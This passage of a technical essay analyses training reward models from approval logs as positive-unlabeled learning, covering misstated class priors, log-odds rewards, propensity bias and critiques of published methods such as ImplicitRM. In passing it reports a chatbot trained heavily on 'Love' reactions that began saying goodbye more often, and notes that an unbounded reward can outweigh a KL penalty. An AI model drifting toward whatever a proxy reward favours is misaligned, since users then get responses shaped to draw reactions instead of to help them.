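If the reward is the predicted probability, the gap between A and B is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 with the correct share and 0.3 when k is 0.5. Halving β therefore gives the same policy as the correct share did. Developers usually choose β by trying several values, so they might correct the error without noticing it.

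That correction fails if the reward has other parts. Suppose the developer deducts 0.4 from long responses, and the type A response is long. With the correct share, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.3 after the deduction, so training favors A. With k = 0.5, the scores are 0.05 and 0.15, so training favors B.

Rescaling also stops working above k = 1.11, because a predicted probability cannot exceed 1. If the developer assumes that users value everything, type A gets 1 and type B gets 0.5. Any other kind of output that at least 60% of users value would also get 1, so training would not favor type A over it.

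### Log-odds as rewards

Developers often use the raw score r(x), the log-odds of the prediction, as the reward. A wrong share then changes the gaps between scores by different amounts. In the table, β = 1 and the starting model is equally likely to write either type.

| Assumed share | k | Predictions for A and B | Gap in score | Factor on the odds of A | Type A after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
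| 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.045, 0.015 | 1.13 | 3.1 | 76% |
| 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.45, 0.15 | 1.53 | 4.6 | 82% |
| 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.75, 0.25 | 2.20 | 9 | 90% |
| 0.60 (correct) | 1 | 0.9, 0.3 | 3.04 | 21 | 95% |
| 0.65 | 1.08 | 0.975, 0.325 | 4.39 | 81 | 99% |
| 0.667 | 1.11 | 1, 0.333 | No limit | No limit | 100% |

The first row is equivalent to counting silence as disapproval, which in effect assumes users valued only the 3% of outputs they approved.

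Assuming too high a share can distort the factor on the odds much more than assuming too low a share. When k is small, the log-odds are close to the logarithm of the probability, so the factor never falls below 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, but it has no upper limit. Assuming a share 10 points too low cuts the factor from 21 to 9, while assuming one 5 points too high raises it to 81.

In this example, a stronger preference for type A does no harm, because users like type A better. Even the weakest preference in the table brings the share of valued outputs to 75%, compared with 87% for the correct reward. But real scores contain mistakes, which is dangerous because a reward that grows without limit eventually outweighs any KL penalty.

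With only two types, a developer could make up for any finite gap by changing β, but this doesn't work with three. If a third type, D, has a value probability of 0.6, then with the correct share, moving from B to D raises the score by 1.25 and moving from D to A raises it by 1.79. With k = 0.5, those gains are 0.89 and 0.65. The distorted reward therefore gives the larger bonus for turning a poor answer into a decent one, when it should go to turning a decent answer into a very good one, and no value of β can reverse that.

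A real change in the share leaves the gaps in log-odds the same. Suppose the share of valued outputs falls from 60% to 40%, while the mix of types among valued outputs and among the others stays the same. The value probabilities become 0.8 for type A and 0.16 for type B, and the gap in log-odds is still 3.04. A real change multiplies every output's odds by the same number, which adds a constant to every score, whereas a misstated share multiplies the probabilities and so distorts the gaps.

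Chance variation in the log can also push a score to infinity, even when the assumed share is right. A flexible model keeps raising the score of any group of outputs whose approval rate reaches the label frequency implied by the assumed share. At a share of 0.6, that frequency is 5%, slightly above type A's 4.5%, and a group of 1,000 type A outputs would reach it by chance about a quarter of the time. At a share of 0.5, the frequency is 6%, and the same group would reach it under 2% of the time. A developer who plans to use log-odds as rewards therefore has a reason to assume a share somewhat below the best estimate.

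### Capping the scores

Kato and colleagues avoid infinite scores by capping the predicted probability slightly below 1. They point out that their training problem has no solution without the cap.

The cap is a technical setting that keeps training stable, but it also determines the reward. At an assumed share of 0.667, a cap of 0.99 multiplies the odds of type A by 198. Raising only the cap, to 0.999, increases that factor to 1,998.

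A cap also creates ties among the highest-scoring outputs. With Elkan and Noto's estimate of 0.8 and a cap of 0.99, every kind of output that at least 75% of users value gets the same score. A developer who generates several responses and keeps the best one would then choose at random among the good ones.

Kiryo and colleagues' non-negative loss instead puts a floor of zero under the estimated loss on outputs that users did not value. If the model gives each type a single score, the floor has no effect in the running example while the assumed share is below 0.667. At a share of 0.8, the quantity in question is

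0.3 × ℓ⁻(B) − 0.1 × ℓ⁻(A).

Without the floor, training would make this quantity arbitrarily negative by raising type A's score. The floor prevents that but leaves another way to reduce the loss. If both scores are very high, and type A's is more than three times type B's, the quantity stays at zero and the loss on the positive examples also approaches zero. A model that predicts users value everything therefore has the lowest possible loss. Training approaches that solution more and more slowly, so the predictions depend on when the developer stops training.

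*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2020) replaces the floor with an absolute value, so that the loss penalizes negative estimates directly. This simplifies training, and in the paper's tests it was at least as accurate as the floor on 10 of 14 datasets, though most differences were too small to be meaningful. The absolute value doesn't solve the problem here, because scores in a ratio of three to one would make the estimate almost exactly zero, and the rest of the loss would still favor very high scores.

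A higher assumed share also makes memorising more attractive. The network imagined earlier, which memorised the approvals, had an estimated risk of −5.7 at the correct share. Its estimated risk would be about −2.7 at an assumed share of 0.3 and about zero at 0.03.

### Why rankings hide the error

Multiplying every prediction by k leaves their order unchanged, so measures of ranking hardly change when the share is wrong. The most common such measure, the AUC (area under the curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen output that its user valued scores higher than a randomly chosen output that its user did not value, with ties counting as half. In the running example, the AUC is 0.81 for every assumed share in the table.

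Accuracy depends on the threshold as well as the order in which the reward ranks outputs. A filter that passes type A and rejects type B agrees with users 80% of the time. If the assumed share falls below 0.333, the filter rejects everything and its accuracy drops to 40%, while the AUC stays at 0.81. Between 0.333 and 1, accuracy doesn't change, because neither type crosses the threshold. On real data, with many kinds of output, accuracy would decline more gradually as one kind after another crossed the threshold.

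With limited data, a wrong share can still affect the ranking, because it changes how much training responds to chance patterns in the approvals.

Some ranking measures also use the share themselves. *Partial AUC* counts only those thresholds that let through a small enough proportion of unsatisfactory outputs, known as the false-positive rate. A developer without disapprovals has to estimate that rate from the assumed share π′. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* shows that the error in the estimate is

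(π − π′) / (1 − π′) × (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

A filter that passes only type A lets through 75% of valued outputs and 12.5% of the others. A developer who assumes a share of 0.3 would estimate the second figure at 39%, and would wrongly exclude this filter from the measure if the limit were 20%. A developer who assumes a share of 0.667 would estimate the same figure at zero, though the filter passes 5,000 outputs that disappointed someone.

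### Experiments with misstated shares

The widest test of misstated shares used a ranking measure. Dorigatti, Schweisthal and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Efficient Imbalanced Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Self-supervision*, trained networks to tell photographs of vehicles from those of animals. They had 600 labeled vehicles and an unlabeled set of 2,400 vehicles and 30,000 animals, so the true share in the unlabeled set was about 7%. To misstate the share, they multiplied it by factors from 0.1 to 10.

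Assuming too low a share did not reduce the AUC. Assuming too high a share reduced it only when the assumed share was at least about five times the true one, and at ten times training became unstable. A network first trained on the images without labels was less affected than one trained from scratch.

The loss they used probably explains part of this tolerance. It always gives the labeled positives half of the total weight, whatever the assumed share. With unlimited data, an output then passes the filter if

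H(x) > (F(x) − π′H(x)) / (1 − π′),

which simplifies to H(x) > F(x). The assumed share π′ cancels out. Since H(x)/F(x) equals v(x)/π, the filter passes exactly those outputs that users are more likely than average to value. In the running example it passes type A and rejects type B. A developer who wants only to separate better-than-average outputs from the rest can therefore use this weighting without knowing the share. It can't enforce a fixed standard such as 70% satisfaction.

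Two other results from the same study show that a method can rank images well and still have a bad threshold. One comparison method had an AUC of 98.9 out of 100 but classified almost every test image as an animal. Its F1 score, which combines the share of positives found with the share of positive predictions that were right, was 0.15 out of 100.

Dorigatti and colleagues also tried treating all unlabeled images as negative and weighting all images equally. The resulting classifier predicted "negative" for every image, which they attributed to the small number of positives. The k·v(x) formula predicts the same outcome, because they had labeled a fifth of the vehicles, so even an unmistakable vehicle would get a prediction of only 0.2.

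Rankings were also stable in a later test. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* varied the assumed share from a quarter of the true share to four times the true share on 14 datasets, with only 25% of the positives labeled. The average area under the precision–recall curve, another ranking measure, changed little across that range, even when some positives were more likely than others to be labeled.

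Hammoudeh and Lowd measured classification errors, which are more informative about filters. In their setting, the labeled positives cover only some of the kinds of positive that appear later, so their methods use two shares, one for the training data and one for the test data. They set each share to its true value, 20% too low, or 20% too high, giving nine combinations. The table shows error rates, averaged over 100 trials, for two of their methods. PURR trains a single classifier, while PU2aPNU uses one classifier to prepare the data for another.

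| Task | PURR, correct shares | PURR, worst case | PU2aPNU, correct shares | PU2aPNU, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 9.2% | 25.3% | 7.4% | 18.0% |
| Newsgroup posts | 13.8% | 18.7% | 12.8% | 15.0% |
| Photographs | 13.7% | 20.8% | 14.4% | 17.5% |

Setting the shares 20% off more than doubled the error rate on digits. The effect on newsgroup posts and photographs was smaller, which Hammoudeh and Lowd attribute to the richer features they took from pretrained networks. Reward models usually start from a pretrained language model too, so those results are probably the better guide for them. Some wrong settings did slightly better than the correct ones. On digits, for example, PU2aPNU's error rate fell to 6.6% when only the test share was 20% too low.

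PURR always did worst when the assumed training share was too high and the assumed test share too low. Its formula contains the ratio (1 − test share) / (1 − training share). On the digits task, both true shares were 0.5, so the ratio should have been 1, but assuming a training share of 0.6 and a test share of 0.4 raised it to 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. This problem could affect a developer who combines an old log with new traffic, but not one with a single approval log, who needs only one share.

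Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested a version that ranks the unlabeled examples and treats the top ones as positive, up to the assumed share. They report that a wrong share often made this version much less accurate. Garg and colleagues' training loop has a similar step that sets aside the outputs that most resemble approvals.

Hammoudeh and Lowd used the sigmoid loss for their final classifiers, and Dorigatti and colleagues also used it. That loss doesn't produce value probabilities, so these experiments are evidence about filters and rankings but don't measure what happens to log-odds rewards.

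### A limit on the damage

For some losses, the harm from a wrong share has a ceiling. The assumed share appears in the unbiased risk only once, multiplying the average of ℓ⁺ − ℓ⁻ over valued outputs. The error in the risk is therefore the error in the share times that average. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* uses this to derive a bound. For two classes, if the average can never be larger than C in size, then

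excess risk ≤ 2C × |assumed share − true share| + sampling error.

The excess risk is how much worse the trained model does than the best available one. The factor of 2 is there because a wrong share can make the trained model look better than it is and the best model look worse.

With the sigmoid loss, C is 1. For an assumed share of 0.3, the bound allows an excess of 0.6. The actual excess is 0.4, because the filter rejects everything, which raises its error rate from 20% to 60%. Any assumed share between 0.333 and 1 gives no excess, so the actual excess can jump suddenly even though the bound is linear.

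The logistic loss has no maximum, so the bound does not cover it. At an assumed share of 0.3, its average excess in the running example is only 0.26 per output. At 0.667, which is off by less than seven percentage points, the model assigns probability 1 to users valuing each type A output. But 5,000 of those outputs disappointed someone, so the excess is infinite.

The same study tested misstated shares in a task with several classes of clothing photographs. The average F1 score barely changed when the errors were small, then declined smoothly as they grew. The drop was modest even when the researchers spread the error across the classes in the most harmful way.

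The study also suggests checking the estimated share by repeating the training with it raised and lowered by 10%, 20% and 30%. A developer who uses log-odds as rewards should compare the gaps between scores, because the problem can fail to show up in accuracy or AUC. In the running example, raising or lowering the correct share by 10% changes neither accuracy nor AUC, but training multiplies the odds of type A by about 12 at a share of 0.54 and by about 200 at 0.66.

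## When some kinds of output draw approval more readily

The calculations so far assume constant propensity, but people may tap a heart more readily for a pleasant answer than for a correct one. Suppose users approve 2% of the type A outputs they value and 8% of the type B outputs they value. The value probabilities stay at 0.9 and 0.3.

| | Type A | Type B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
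| Valued | 45,000 | 15,000 | 60,000 |
| Approved | 900 | 1,200 | 2,100 |
| Approval rate | 1.8% | 2.4% | 2.1% |

Type B now draws more approvals, although users value type A three times as often. The gap of 300 approvals is far too large to be due to chance, so a longer log would only make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

Knowing the overall share of outputs that users value doesn't help. An audit would still find that share to be 60%, so the label frequency would be 0.021 / 0.6 = 0.035. Dividing the approval rates by 0.035 gives value probabilities of 0.51 for type A and 0.69 for type B, so a filter that requires 60% satisfaction would pass type B and reject type A. An estimator that relies on irreducibility would put the share at 87.5% and imply that users value every type B output.

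Researchers call this setting "selected at random" (SAR), which is easy to confuse with SCAR. Under SAR, the approval propensity e(x) may depend on any recorded feature of the output. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) proposes a test of whether the propensity is constant, as SCAR assumes.

### When the ranking survives

The approval rate is e(x) · v(x), so the damage depends on what makes e(x) vary.

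If the propensity depends only on the prompt, approval rates still rank responses to the same prompt correctly. Suppose users approve 8% of the coding answers they value and 2% of the small talk they value, and that each prompt has a good response that 90% of users would value and a poor one that 30% would. The approval rates are then 7.2% and 2.4% for coding, and 1.8% and 0.6% for small talk. The good response has the higher rate for each prompt, but the poor coding answer also has a higher rate than the good small talk. A developer can therefore use approval rates to pick the best of several responses to one prompt, but not to apply one threshold to all prompts.

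Training a policy also compares responses to the same prompt, but the incentive can be stronger for some kinds of output than others. If the reward is the predicted approval probability, the gap between good and poor responses is 0.048 for coding and 0.012 for small talk. Using log-odds as the reward makes the gaps nearly equal, at 1.15 and 1.11, because a small propensity adds nearly the same amount to every score for a given prompt.

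If the propensity never falls as the value probability rises, e(x) · v(x) rises with v(x), so ranking outputs by approval rate also ranks them correctly by value, even across prompts. Kato, Teshima and Honda (2019), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with a Selection Bias*, use an ordering assumption of this kind to learn a score that ranks examples correctly, and then choose a threshold for it. The distances between scores can still be wrong. If e(x) were 0.05 · v(x), the approval rates would be 4.05% for type A and 0.45% for type B, a ratio of nine, although the ratio of their value probabilities is three.

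A propensity that depends on the style of the response can reverse a ranking, as it does in the running example. Type A has three times the value of type B, so their order reverses once the propensity for B is more than three times that for A. A style-dependent propensity is the most worrying case for a reward model, because the policy controls its own style. For instance, when Han and colleagues trained a Meta chatbot heavily on "Love" reactions, it began saying goodbye more often.

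### Why the log cannot separate value from propensity

The log determines only the product e(x) · v(x). For each kind of output, a developer could pick any value probability between the approval rate and 1, and dividing the approval rate by it would give a propensity consistent with the log. The following explanations all produce approval rates of 1.8% and 2.4%.

| Explanation | Value probability, A and B | Propensity, A and B |
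|---|---|---|
| The truth in the example | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.02, 0.08 |
| The truth with the two factors swapped | 0.02, 0.08 | 0.9, 0.3 |
| Constant propensity, 60% audit | 0.51, 0.69 | 0.035, 0.035 |
| Silence always means disapproval | 0.018, 0.024 | 1, 1 |
| Users value everything | 1, 1 | 0.018, 0.024 |
| Both factors equal | 0.134, 0.155 | 0.134, 0.155 |

The overall share could therefore be anything from 2.1% to 100%, and either type could be the better one.

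When the propensity is constant, the developer can recover it by assuming that there is some kind of output users always value. Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2022) prove in *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data* that this assumption is not enough when the propensity can vary freely. From such an anchor, the developer can learn the propensity only for that kind of output.

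They also show that assuming the right order doesn't determine the values. Let a(x) be the approval rate and a_max the highest approval rate of any kind of output. For any whole number N, the pair

v(x) = (a(x) / a_max)^(1/N) and e(x) = a(x) / v(x)

fits the log, makes the best kind of output certain to satisfy, and keeps the propensity from falling as value rises. (Their published example omits the division by a_max, without which no output would be certain to satisfy unless users always approved it.) In the original log, with approval rates of 4.5% and 1.5%, type A gets a value probability of 1 for every N. Type B gets 0.33 for N = 1, 0.58 for N = 2 and 0.69 for N = 3.

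### Using known propensities

If the propensities e(x) are known, *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) corrects for them by dividing each predicted approval rate by e(x), which here gives 0.018 / 0.02 = 0.9 and 0.024 / 0.08 = 0.3.

The same information can go into the training loss. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) counts each approval as 1 / e(x) positive examples, which is 50 for type A and 12.5 for type B. The 900 approvals for type A therefore count as 45,000 positive examples and the 1,200 for type B as 15,000, which are the true numbers of valued outputs. The method also removes the same numbers of negative examples, as the unbiased risk does. It doesn't need the class prior, because the weights add up to 60,000 valued outputs out of 100,000.

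Large weights make the estimate noisy, and the paper's error bound understates this noise. Under the bound, with 100,000 outputs and losses between 0 and 1, the estimated loss should be within about 0.004 of the true loss 95% of the time. But if a model predicts that nobody values anything, its average absolute error is the share of valued outputs, and in the example the 95% margin for that estimate is about 0.03, seven times the bound. The bound is too small because its proof treats a weighted loss as no larger than an unweighted one, although a type A approval has a weight of 50.

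Wrong propensities cause a bias that Bekker and colleagues express in a formula. With unlimited data and the logistic loss, it implies that the model learns

v(x) × (true propensity / assumed propensity).

If that ratio is the same for every output, it works like the prior ratio k and doesn't change the ranking, but the ranking may change if the ratio differs between types. Assuming too low a propensity is more dangerous than assuming too high a one. If the developer assumed 0.01 for type A, the formula would give 1.8, so type A's score would rise without limit.

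Part of the propensity may be visible in the product's records. Kato, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Debiased Learning from Positive, Unlabeled, and Exposure Data*, point out that a positive is recorded only when a user is exposed to an item and then gives it a positive label, so they add data on exposure.

Suppose type A answers are long and push the heart button off the screen, so that only a quarter of users see it. All users see the button under the shorter type B answers, and 8% of satisfied users who see a button tap it. That would produce the propensities of 0.02 and 0.08. A developer who recorded which buttons were visible could count only those outputs and get approval rates of 7.2% for type A and 2.4% for type B, which are in the right order and ratio.

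This would fail if satisfied users were more likely to scroll down to the button. It also wouldn't correct for people who see both buttons and prefer to give hearts to friendly answers.

### Features that affect only one factor

Bekker and colleagues also consider unknown propensities. They assume that e(x) depends on only a few features, such as the user's device. A developer can then group log entries that share the same values of those features. Propensity is constant within each group, so the ordinary methods apply to each group separately.

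However, each group must contain some kind of output that users almost always value. In the running example, the propensity differs by type, so the groups are type A and type B. Because each group has a single approval rate, an estimator that relies on irreducibility would conclude that users value every output in both.

Anchors in both groups would solve the problem. Suppose users value every unit conversion, and some conversions come in the plain style of type A and others in the friendly style of type B. If users approved 2% of the plain conversions and 8% of the friendly ones, those rates would be the two propensities. At 2%, the developer would need about 1,500 plain conversions to collect 30 approvals.

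A feature that changes only the propensity does little to distinguish between explanations of the approval rates. If a developer doubled the size of the heart button for a random half of users, and this doubled every propensity, the approval rates for those users would rise to 3.6% and 4.8%. But every explanation in the table with propensities of at most 0.5 predicts the same increase. The experiment would show how much the button's size affects approvals, but not how many satisfied users ignore the button.

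Splitting the log into many groups leaves little data in each, so Bekker and colleagues propose fitting both factors together, in a procedure known as expectation-maximisation:

1. Train an initial value model that treats silence as disapproval, and use it to start a propensity model.
2. For each unlabeled output, calculate the probability that its user valued it anyway, v(1 − e) / (1 − ev), from the current models.
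3. Retrain the value model with those probabilities as labels, and with a label of 1 for every approval.
4. Retrain the propensity model to predict approvals, giving each output a weight equal to the probability that its user valued it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the models settle.

In 2018, they tested the procedure on eight datasets, adding artificial features that set propensities between 0.2 and 0.8 and giving it the list of those features. It ranked examples significantly better than KM2 and TIcE, which assume constant propensity. Counting silence as disapproval also sometimes beat those two methods. The paper explains that a method designed to match the right overall share of positive examples can still pick the wrong ones.

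The evidence that the procedure recovered the propensities is weaker. The paper calls the estimates very accurate because their mean squared error was below 0.1 on all but one dataset. Guessing 0.5 every time would also keep the error below 0.1, since every propensity was within 0.3 of 0.5, and 0.3² is 0.09. Many of the reported errors were much closer to zero, though.

Gerych and colleagues later criticised the procedure because many incorrect pairs of models fit the data as well as the true pair. Restricting which features can affect propensity removes some of those pairs. Without such a restriction, the result depends on where training starts.

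### Assuming a formula

Gerych and colleagues offer two assumptions that do determine the propensity. One is that the classes are separable. Everybody then values any output that ever draws an approval, so that output's approval rate is its propensity. In the running example, this assumption gives both types a value probability of 1.

The other assumption is that propensity is proportional to value, e(x) = k · v(x), and that there is at least one kind of output users always value. The approval rate is then k · v(x)², and k is the highest approval rate. The value probability is therefore √(a(x) / k), which is 1 for type B and 0.87 for type A. This puts the two types in the wrong order because the assumption is false in the example.

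Their experiments also show how much the error rate depends on choosing the right assumption. On census data, the separable-classes method misclassified 35% of people when the propensity varied arbitrarily and the classes hardly overlapped. It misclassified 75% when the researchers made the classes overlap and tied propensity to value. The proportional method misclassified 40% and 25% in the same two settings.

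*PUe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier to tell approved examples from unlabeled ones and uses its prediction as the propensity. The method weights each approval by the inverse of that prediction and scales the weights to sum to 1. A penalty keeps the classifier from memorising which examples have labels.

But such a classifier estimates e(x) · v(x), not e(x). If it worked perfectly in the running example, an approval would get a weight proportional to 1 / 0.018 for type A and 1 / 0.024 for type B. The weighted approvals would then be half type A and half type B, which matches the mix in all traffic rather than the mix among valued outputs. With the correct share of 0.6, the reward model would predict 0.6 for both types and couldn't rank them.

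The method makes sense when classes are separable, as they nearly are in its image tests, where the researchers drew most of the labels from a few subclasses. Adding the weights to the non-negative loss raised accuracy from 87.8% to 92.5% on handwritten digits and from 82.5% to 83.3% on photographs. On brain scans, where the true propensities were unknown, accuracy rose only from 69.2% to 69.4%.

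Another approach is to restrict the shape of both factors. *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues, 2022) models value and propensity each as a logistic function of a weighted sum of features. It proves that the approval rates determine both functions, but not which one is value and which is propensity. To choose between them, it assumes that the value function has the larger coefficients. The theorem requires features that vary continuously, so it doesn't apply to a log with only types A and B, where two approval rates cannot determine four coefficients.

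This approach is fragile when the propensity e(x) is low, because a logistic function is then almost exponential and another pair of functions fits almost as well. That pair replaces each value probability v with 1 − v and each propensity e with e · v / (1 − v). For type A, the value probability changes from 0.9 to 0.1 and the propensity from 0.02 to 0.18. For type B, the value probability changes from 0.3 to 0.7 and the propensity from 0.08 to 0.034. The approval rates stay the same, but type B now has the higher value probability. Only a slight departure from the exponential shape distinguishes the two solutions, and a developer could easily mistake it for a sign of an imperfect model.

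*Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2023) also fits both factors together, and reports results on 20 datasets at least as good as those of earlier propensity methods. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* (Teisseyre, Martens and colleagues, 2025) proposes an assumption about labeling more general than several of the usual ones, and reports faster and more accurate classification. But a log alone can't confirm such an assumption when explanations that violate it fit the log equally well.

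### Adding confidence scores or ratings

Another way to separate the factors is to collect information about value itself. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-Unlabeled Data with Confidence*, assume that every approved output comes with a confidence score, ideally its value probability. They give each approval a weight of

confidence / predicted approval rate.

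With accurate scores this is 1 / e(x), so the weights in the example are again 50 and 12.5. Training then pushes the weighted approvals above outputs drawn from all traffic. The method doesn't require π or c, because they only rescale the loss or add a constant to it.

The confidence scores need not be accurate probabilities. Kumagai and colleagues prove that the best ranking stays the same if the scores are any strictly increasing function of the true value probability. For example, if a judge reported 0.81 and 0.09 instead of 0.9 and 0.3, type A would still come first. But a language model judge might favor friendly answers, as users do. If it gave type B the higher score, the theorem would not apply.

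The table gives the AUC for three tasks in which some positives were more likely than others to have labels. Human annotators supplied the confidence scores in the last column.

| Method | Handwritten digits | Photographs | Photographs, human confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence as disapproval | 0.858 | 0.801 | 0.478 |
| Ranking method assuming constant propensity | 0.883 | 0.862 | 0.581 |
| Method of Kato, Teshima and Honda | 0.884 | 0.844 | 0.511 |
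| Confidence method, all scores set to 1 | 0.877 | 0.837 | 0.600 |
| Confidence method | 0.898 | 0.864 | 0.599 |

Using confidence scores instead of assuming constant propensity improved the ranking of digits but hardly changed the result on photographs. The human scores added nothing, because nearly all of them were close to 1. In the first two columns, the scores came from a classifier trained on 10,000 fully labeled examples, while the main training sets had at most 100 labeled positives. A developer with 10,000 labeled outputs could train a reward model on them directly. The method would be more useful if a product already produced suitable scores for some other purpose.

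Asking users is more direct. Kobalczyk and Van Der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, advocate targeted interventions to overcome the limits of data that only records what happened. For an approval log, this could be an audit that samples each type of output separately.

In the running example, 20 answers about each type would almost always show that users value type A more, even though 2,100 approvals suggest the opposite. With 200 answers about each type, the estimates would be about 0.90 ± 0.04 for type A and 0.30 ± 0.06 for the other type. Dividing each type's approval rate by its estimate would also recover the propensities.

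Such a survey is less sensitive to style than a heart button because it also records dissatisfaction. If a friendly tone doubled the response rate among both satisfied and dissatisfied users, the percentage satisfied would not change. The nonresponse problem described earlier would still remain.

### How ImplicitRM works

ImplicitRM (Wang, Yang and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) is the method designed most directly for approval logs with varying propensity. It describes each output by whether the user valued it and whether the user was "active", meaning that they would act on an output they liked, and it treats an approval as requiring both.

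This gives four groups. The last two columns show how the outputs without a reaction would divide in the running example if the model used the true probabilities.

| Group | Valued? | Active? | Recorded as | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Approved | – | – |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | Unlabeled | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | Unlabeled | 89.8% | 28.3% |
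| Negative and passive | No | No | Unlabeled | 10.0% | 66.0% |

The method trains a value model V and a propensity model T, whose predictions for an output are V(x) and T(x). Leaving out a small constant that keeps the arithmetic stable, the probabilities of the groups for an unlabeled output are

- negative and active: (1 − V)T / (1 − VT);
- positive and passive: V(1 − T) / (1 − VT);
- negative and passive: (1 − V)(1 − T) / (1 − VT).

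These formulas assume that, for a given output, being active is independent of valuing it.

Each training step calculates the group probabilities, holds them fixed, and updates both models with the logistic loss. An output's label is the combined probability of the two positive groups for the value model, and of the two active groups for the propensity model. For an approved output, both labels are 1. The value model becomes the reward model.

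### Whether its objective can find the right answer

Wang and colleagues prove that the value model's loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss with full labels if the estimated group probabilities equal the true ones. The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that training will find the true group probabilities, because calculating them requires knowing the true value probability and propensity.

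In fact, training has no reason to leave a wrong answer that fits the log. Suppose the product V · T already equals the approval rate for some kind of output. Averaged over approved and unlabeled outputs, the value model's label is then

VT + (1 − VT) × V(1 − T) / (1 − VT) = VT + V(1 − T) = V,

which is what the model already predicts. The same calculation for the propensity model gives T. Every row of the earlier table of explanations is therefore a resting point, including "silence always means disapproval" and "users value everything".

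Swapping the two models doesn't change the combined objective either. The swap exchanges the "negative and active" group with the "positive and passive" one and exchanges the two losses, so their sum stays the same. In the running example, the swapped solution assigns value probabilities of 0.02 to type A and 0.08 to type B, which reverses their order. Furmańczyk and colleagues needed an extra assumption to rule out this swap, even with simple logistic functions. ImplicitRM makes no such assumption, and its two models are small neural networks of the same size that receive the same input.

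If the two networks started with identical predictions, they would receive identical updates and both settle at the square root of the approval rate, 0.134 for type A and 0.155 for type B. Real networks start with random differences, so they would settle at a different solution that also fits.

A developer could avoid some of this by giving the propensity model only the prompt as input. The propensity model then couldn't explain differences between responses to the same prompt, so the value model would have to. This restriction would be appropriate if propensity depended only on the prompt. Adding randomly solicited ratings to the value model's training data would work even when a response's style affects propensity, and it would also establish the level of satisfaction.

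### What the ImplicitRM experiments test

The experiments use three public datasets with ratings for every response. HelpSteer has about 37,000 responses with human ratings of helpfulness, UltraFeedback has responses to about 64,000 prompts with overall scores from GPT-4, and PKU-SafeRLHF has over 30,000 dialogues with ratings of how harmful the response is. Wang and colleagues split each set of ratings at its median to decide which responses count as valued, then simulated approvals.

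According to the paper's appendix, the probability that a user acts is 0.5 raised to the power 1 − y, where y is 1 if the user values the response and 0 if not. The probability is therefore 1 for a valued response and 0.5 for any other. The 0.5 doesn't affect the log, because users can't approve a response they don't value. The researchers then hid or restored approvals at random until a chosen fraction of the valued responses had an approval.

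The resulting propensity is constant, so every valued response has the same chance of approval, whatever its topic or style. If the researchers put the original graded ratings into the formula before splitting them, propensity would rise with value, which also preserves rankings. Neither version simulates users who copy facts and ignore small talk, although that is the paper's main example of why the method is needed.

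The table shows R² on the original ratings, after the split at the median. A score of 1 is perfect, and predicting the average for every response scores 0.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence as disapproval | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Unbiased risk | 0.255 | 0.456 | 0.604 |
| Non-negative risk | 0.279 | 0.467 | 0.647 |
| ImplicitRM, no "positive and passive" group | 0.244 | 0.446 | 0.685 |
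| ImplicitRM, propensity model frozen | 0.219 | 0.395 | 0.646 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

R² falls when predictions are on the wrong scale, as well as when they are in the wrong order. In the original running example, with constant propensity, the correct value probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 give an R² of 0.375. Treating silence as disapproval gives predictions of 0.045 and 0.015, which have the same order and the same AUC but an R² of −1.32. The low scores in the first row may therefore come largely from scale. The results at different approval rates fit that explanation. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead over treating silence as disapproval was about 0.65 when 10% of valued responses were approved, and only 0.10 when 90% were. The paper's other measures, mean absolute error and root mean squared error, also depend on scale.

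In the version without the "positive and passive" group, the value model's label is 1 for approved responses and 0 for all others, so its loss is identical to the loss in the first row. Yet this version's R² is higher by 0.126 on HelpSteer and by 0.300 on UltraFeedback. Something other than the loss, perhaps the training settings, must explain the difference. ImplicitRM's lead over the non-negative risk on HelpSteer is only 0.032, so a difference in settings could explain that too.

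Freezing the propensity model also lowered the scores, which the paper takes as evidence that propensities vary. But freezing may not fix the propensity at the best constant value, and the wrong value would lower R² even if the true propensity were constant, as it is in the simulation.

In the main comparison, the researchers trained only small networks on top of FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, a frozen language model that was already a reward model. Its internal features probably carried much of the information about quality before training began. They also tried five general-purpose models on PKU-SafeRLHF. With Qwen3-8B, for example, R² was 0.479 when silence was treated as disapproval and 0.755 with ImplicitRM. ImplicitRM's gain over that method therefore doesn't depend on starting from a reward model, but the test didn't include the non-negative risk.

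Wang and colleagues then used the reward models from PKU-SafeRLHF to train two policies. A language model judged whether the policies' answers to harmful requests were safe. The table gives the share of safe answers for one policy, Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B. The strongest competitors in this test were LaGAM, a method for positive-unlabeled data, and SelectMix, a method for wrong labels.

| Reward model | HarmBench | StrongReject | WildGuardMix |
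|---|---|---|---|
| Silence as disapproval | 0.838 | 0.901 | 0.765 |
| LaGAM | 0.906 | 0.941 | 0.837 |
| SelectMix | 0.903 | 0.944 | 0.841 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.926 | 0.971 | 0.883 |

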